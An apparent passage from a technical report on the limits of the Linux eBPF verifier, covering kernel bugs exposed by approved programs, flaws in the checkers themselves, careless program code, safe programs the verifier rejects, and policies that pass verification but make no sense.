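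Programs that pass the verifier can trigger faults elsewhere in the kernel. *CCAaaS* reports that approved programs exposed kernel bugs that disrupted Meta's production traffic. The bugs appeared unpredictably, which makes them hard to find in testing. A Red Hat support article describes an eBPF program crashing the Linux kernel, with CrowdStrike's Falcon as the process involved. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) finds that many security risks arise while programs run and interact with other parts of the kernel.

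The checking software can also contain errors. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in an experimental checker that works alongside the verifier. This checker uses mathematical proofs to let the kernel accept safe programs that the verifier would reject. Some of the bugs could have allowed unsafe programs to load. The researchers have since built a replacement and formally proved that it works correctly.

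An approved program may still be badly written. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust. Across 115 programs, the tool found 137 places where the code called a kernel function without checking whether the call succeeded. Such an error could make an enforcement program apply a rule to an empty or outdated file name. The worst bug the researchers found copied about four kilobytes of kernel memory into user space for each file name the program handled.

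The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made for this reason. Developers had to split one program into seven parts. These rejections make it harder to put complicated decisions in the kernel, and the verifier doesn't check decisions made in user space.

The verifier also does not check whether a rule makes sense. A program that refused every request to open a file could pass verification and leave the machine as useless as a crash would. Meta had a milder problem of this kind when it rolled one program back to an earlier version that wrote data in a valid but incompatible format. About a quarter of the traffic under the program's control behaved incorrectly. Releasing a change to a few machines first can limit the damage from such errors, even unanticipated ones.
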